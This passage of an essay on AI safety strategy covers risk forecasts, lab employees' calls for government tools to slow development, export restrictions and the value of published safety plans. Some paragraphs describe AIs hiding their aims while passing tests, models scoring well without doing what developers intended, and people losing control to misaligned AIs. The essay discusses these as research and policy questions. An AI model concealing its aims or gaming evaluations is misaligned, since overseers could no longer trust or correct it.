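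This helps Karnofsky, but less than it seems to, because most of these figures are forecasts of what will happen, rather than estimates of what would happen if nobody responded to the danger. Someone who says 10 per cent may be assuming a strong response, and in that case the low figure is no reason to do without one. Some of the institute's forecasters said they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

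Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people are likely to treat them, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless AI companies slow down substantially, though he doesn't expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years.

Optimists and pessimists both expect today's models to behave well, so more good behaviour won't settle this. Better evidence would come from a method that reliably found hidden aims in models that had passed every other test. If it kept finding such aims in models that nobody had tampered with, optimists should become much more worried. If the method worked well and found nothing in several generations of stronger models, pessimists would have a good reason to raise their estimate of how likely things are to go well by default.

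### Is there anyone to carry it out?

A plan that nobody can adopt may still teach people something, but it won't protect them. One that covers every developer needs governments.

Many people inside the labs don't think their employers can manage the most important steps alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the industry. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, before anyone had agreed on a plan for using them. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, who helped write OpenAI's 2022 approach and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to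 start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

Competition is only one explanation for why nobody is willing to adopt a plan. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab. One part of Patel's November discussion is titled "There is no plan, because people are in denial". These explanations call for different remedies. Companies afraid of losing a race need a way to check that their rivals have slowed down too. A company that trusts only itself might keep going even if it could check, and people in denial would first have to be convinced that there is a problem.

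Governments look unprepared, but they do have power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) calls the conversation about AI "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. But on 12 June the American government used its existing power over exports to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had put the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's release on safety grounds at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030.

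A government that can block one model's release could enforce one step of a plan. Running a slowdown would take much more, because a lab can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, and a foreign lab may ignore the order. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on an easier first step, which is for America to stop antagonising China if it thinks it may one day need a treaty.

The employees' request is a fairly good test. If the American government paid for the tools and began technical talks with China, sceptics of detailed plans should accept that there may be someone to write them for. If it kept refusing despite the polls, people who write plans for governments should probably work more on winning political support and on measures that labs or foundations can carry out themselves.

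Some arguments about adoption arise because people use the word "plan" differently. Plan A exists, so a person who still says there is no plan may mean that nobody in power has agreed to one. Publishing another plan would not resolve that complaint.

### Assumptions and promises

People also disagree about whether publishing a plan helps readers find mistakes or makes guesses look like knowledge and commits people to them too early.

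Shendruk's complaint about extinction estimates could also apply to plans, since dates and percentages lend authority to whatever they describe. But writing a plan out plainly can make its weaknesses easier to see. Patel summarises the approach to alignment that Christiano described. For the next few generations of models, developers would build better ways to grade a model's work and fix the cases in which it scores well without doing what they wanted. After that, the hope is that AIs will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. Few readers will find this falsely reassuring, because it shows which part of the approach is only a hope. A critic can then ask how anyone would know that the AIs had found the right answer.

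People can also commit themselves too early without publishing anything. The informal plan of 2024 guided many careers and much of the field's money for about two years before anyone published it. NASA ordered a spacecraft before deciding how to reach the Moon, and engineers would have had to redesign it even if the plan had never been published. In both cases the trouble came from spending on an assumption that might be wrong. Publishing the assumption early at least gives other people a chance to object.

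Part of the remaining disagreement arises because people use "plan" to mean two things. One is a list of assumptions and the steps that depend on them, which is mostly what Rob Bensinger asked the labs for in 2022. The other is a promise to take those steps. A lab can correct an assumption with little harm. Kokotajlo's reputation probably didn't suffer when he said within weeks that part of his scenario should have been different. But a lab loses trust when it breaks a promise, as Anthropic did when it loosened its commitment to pause.

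Rivals still need promises when they have to rely on each other, as in a joint slowdown. They then risk committing too early, to a limit or a measure they don't yet understand. Kaplan's objections to perplexity as a measure are an example.

Labs could test much of this themselves. Each could publish its main assumptions and the result that would make it give up each one. When such a result came in, outsiders could check whether the lab had moved its people and computing power or had only rewritten the document. The fear of false confidence would look overdone if labs usually moved them, but if labs mostly rewrote the document, critics would have been right to distrust published plans.
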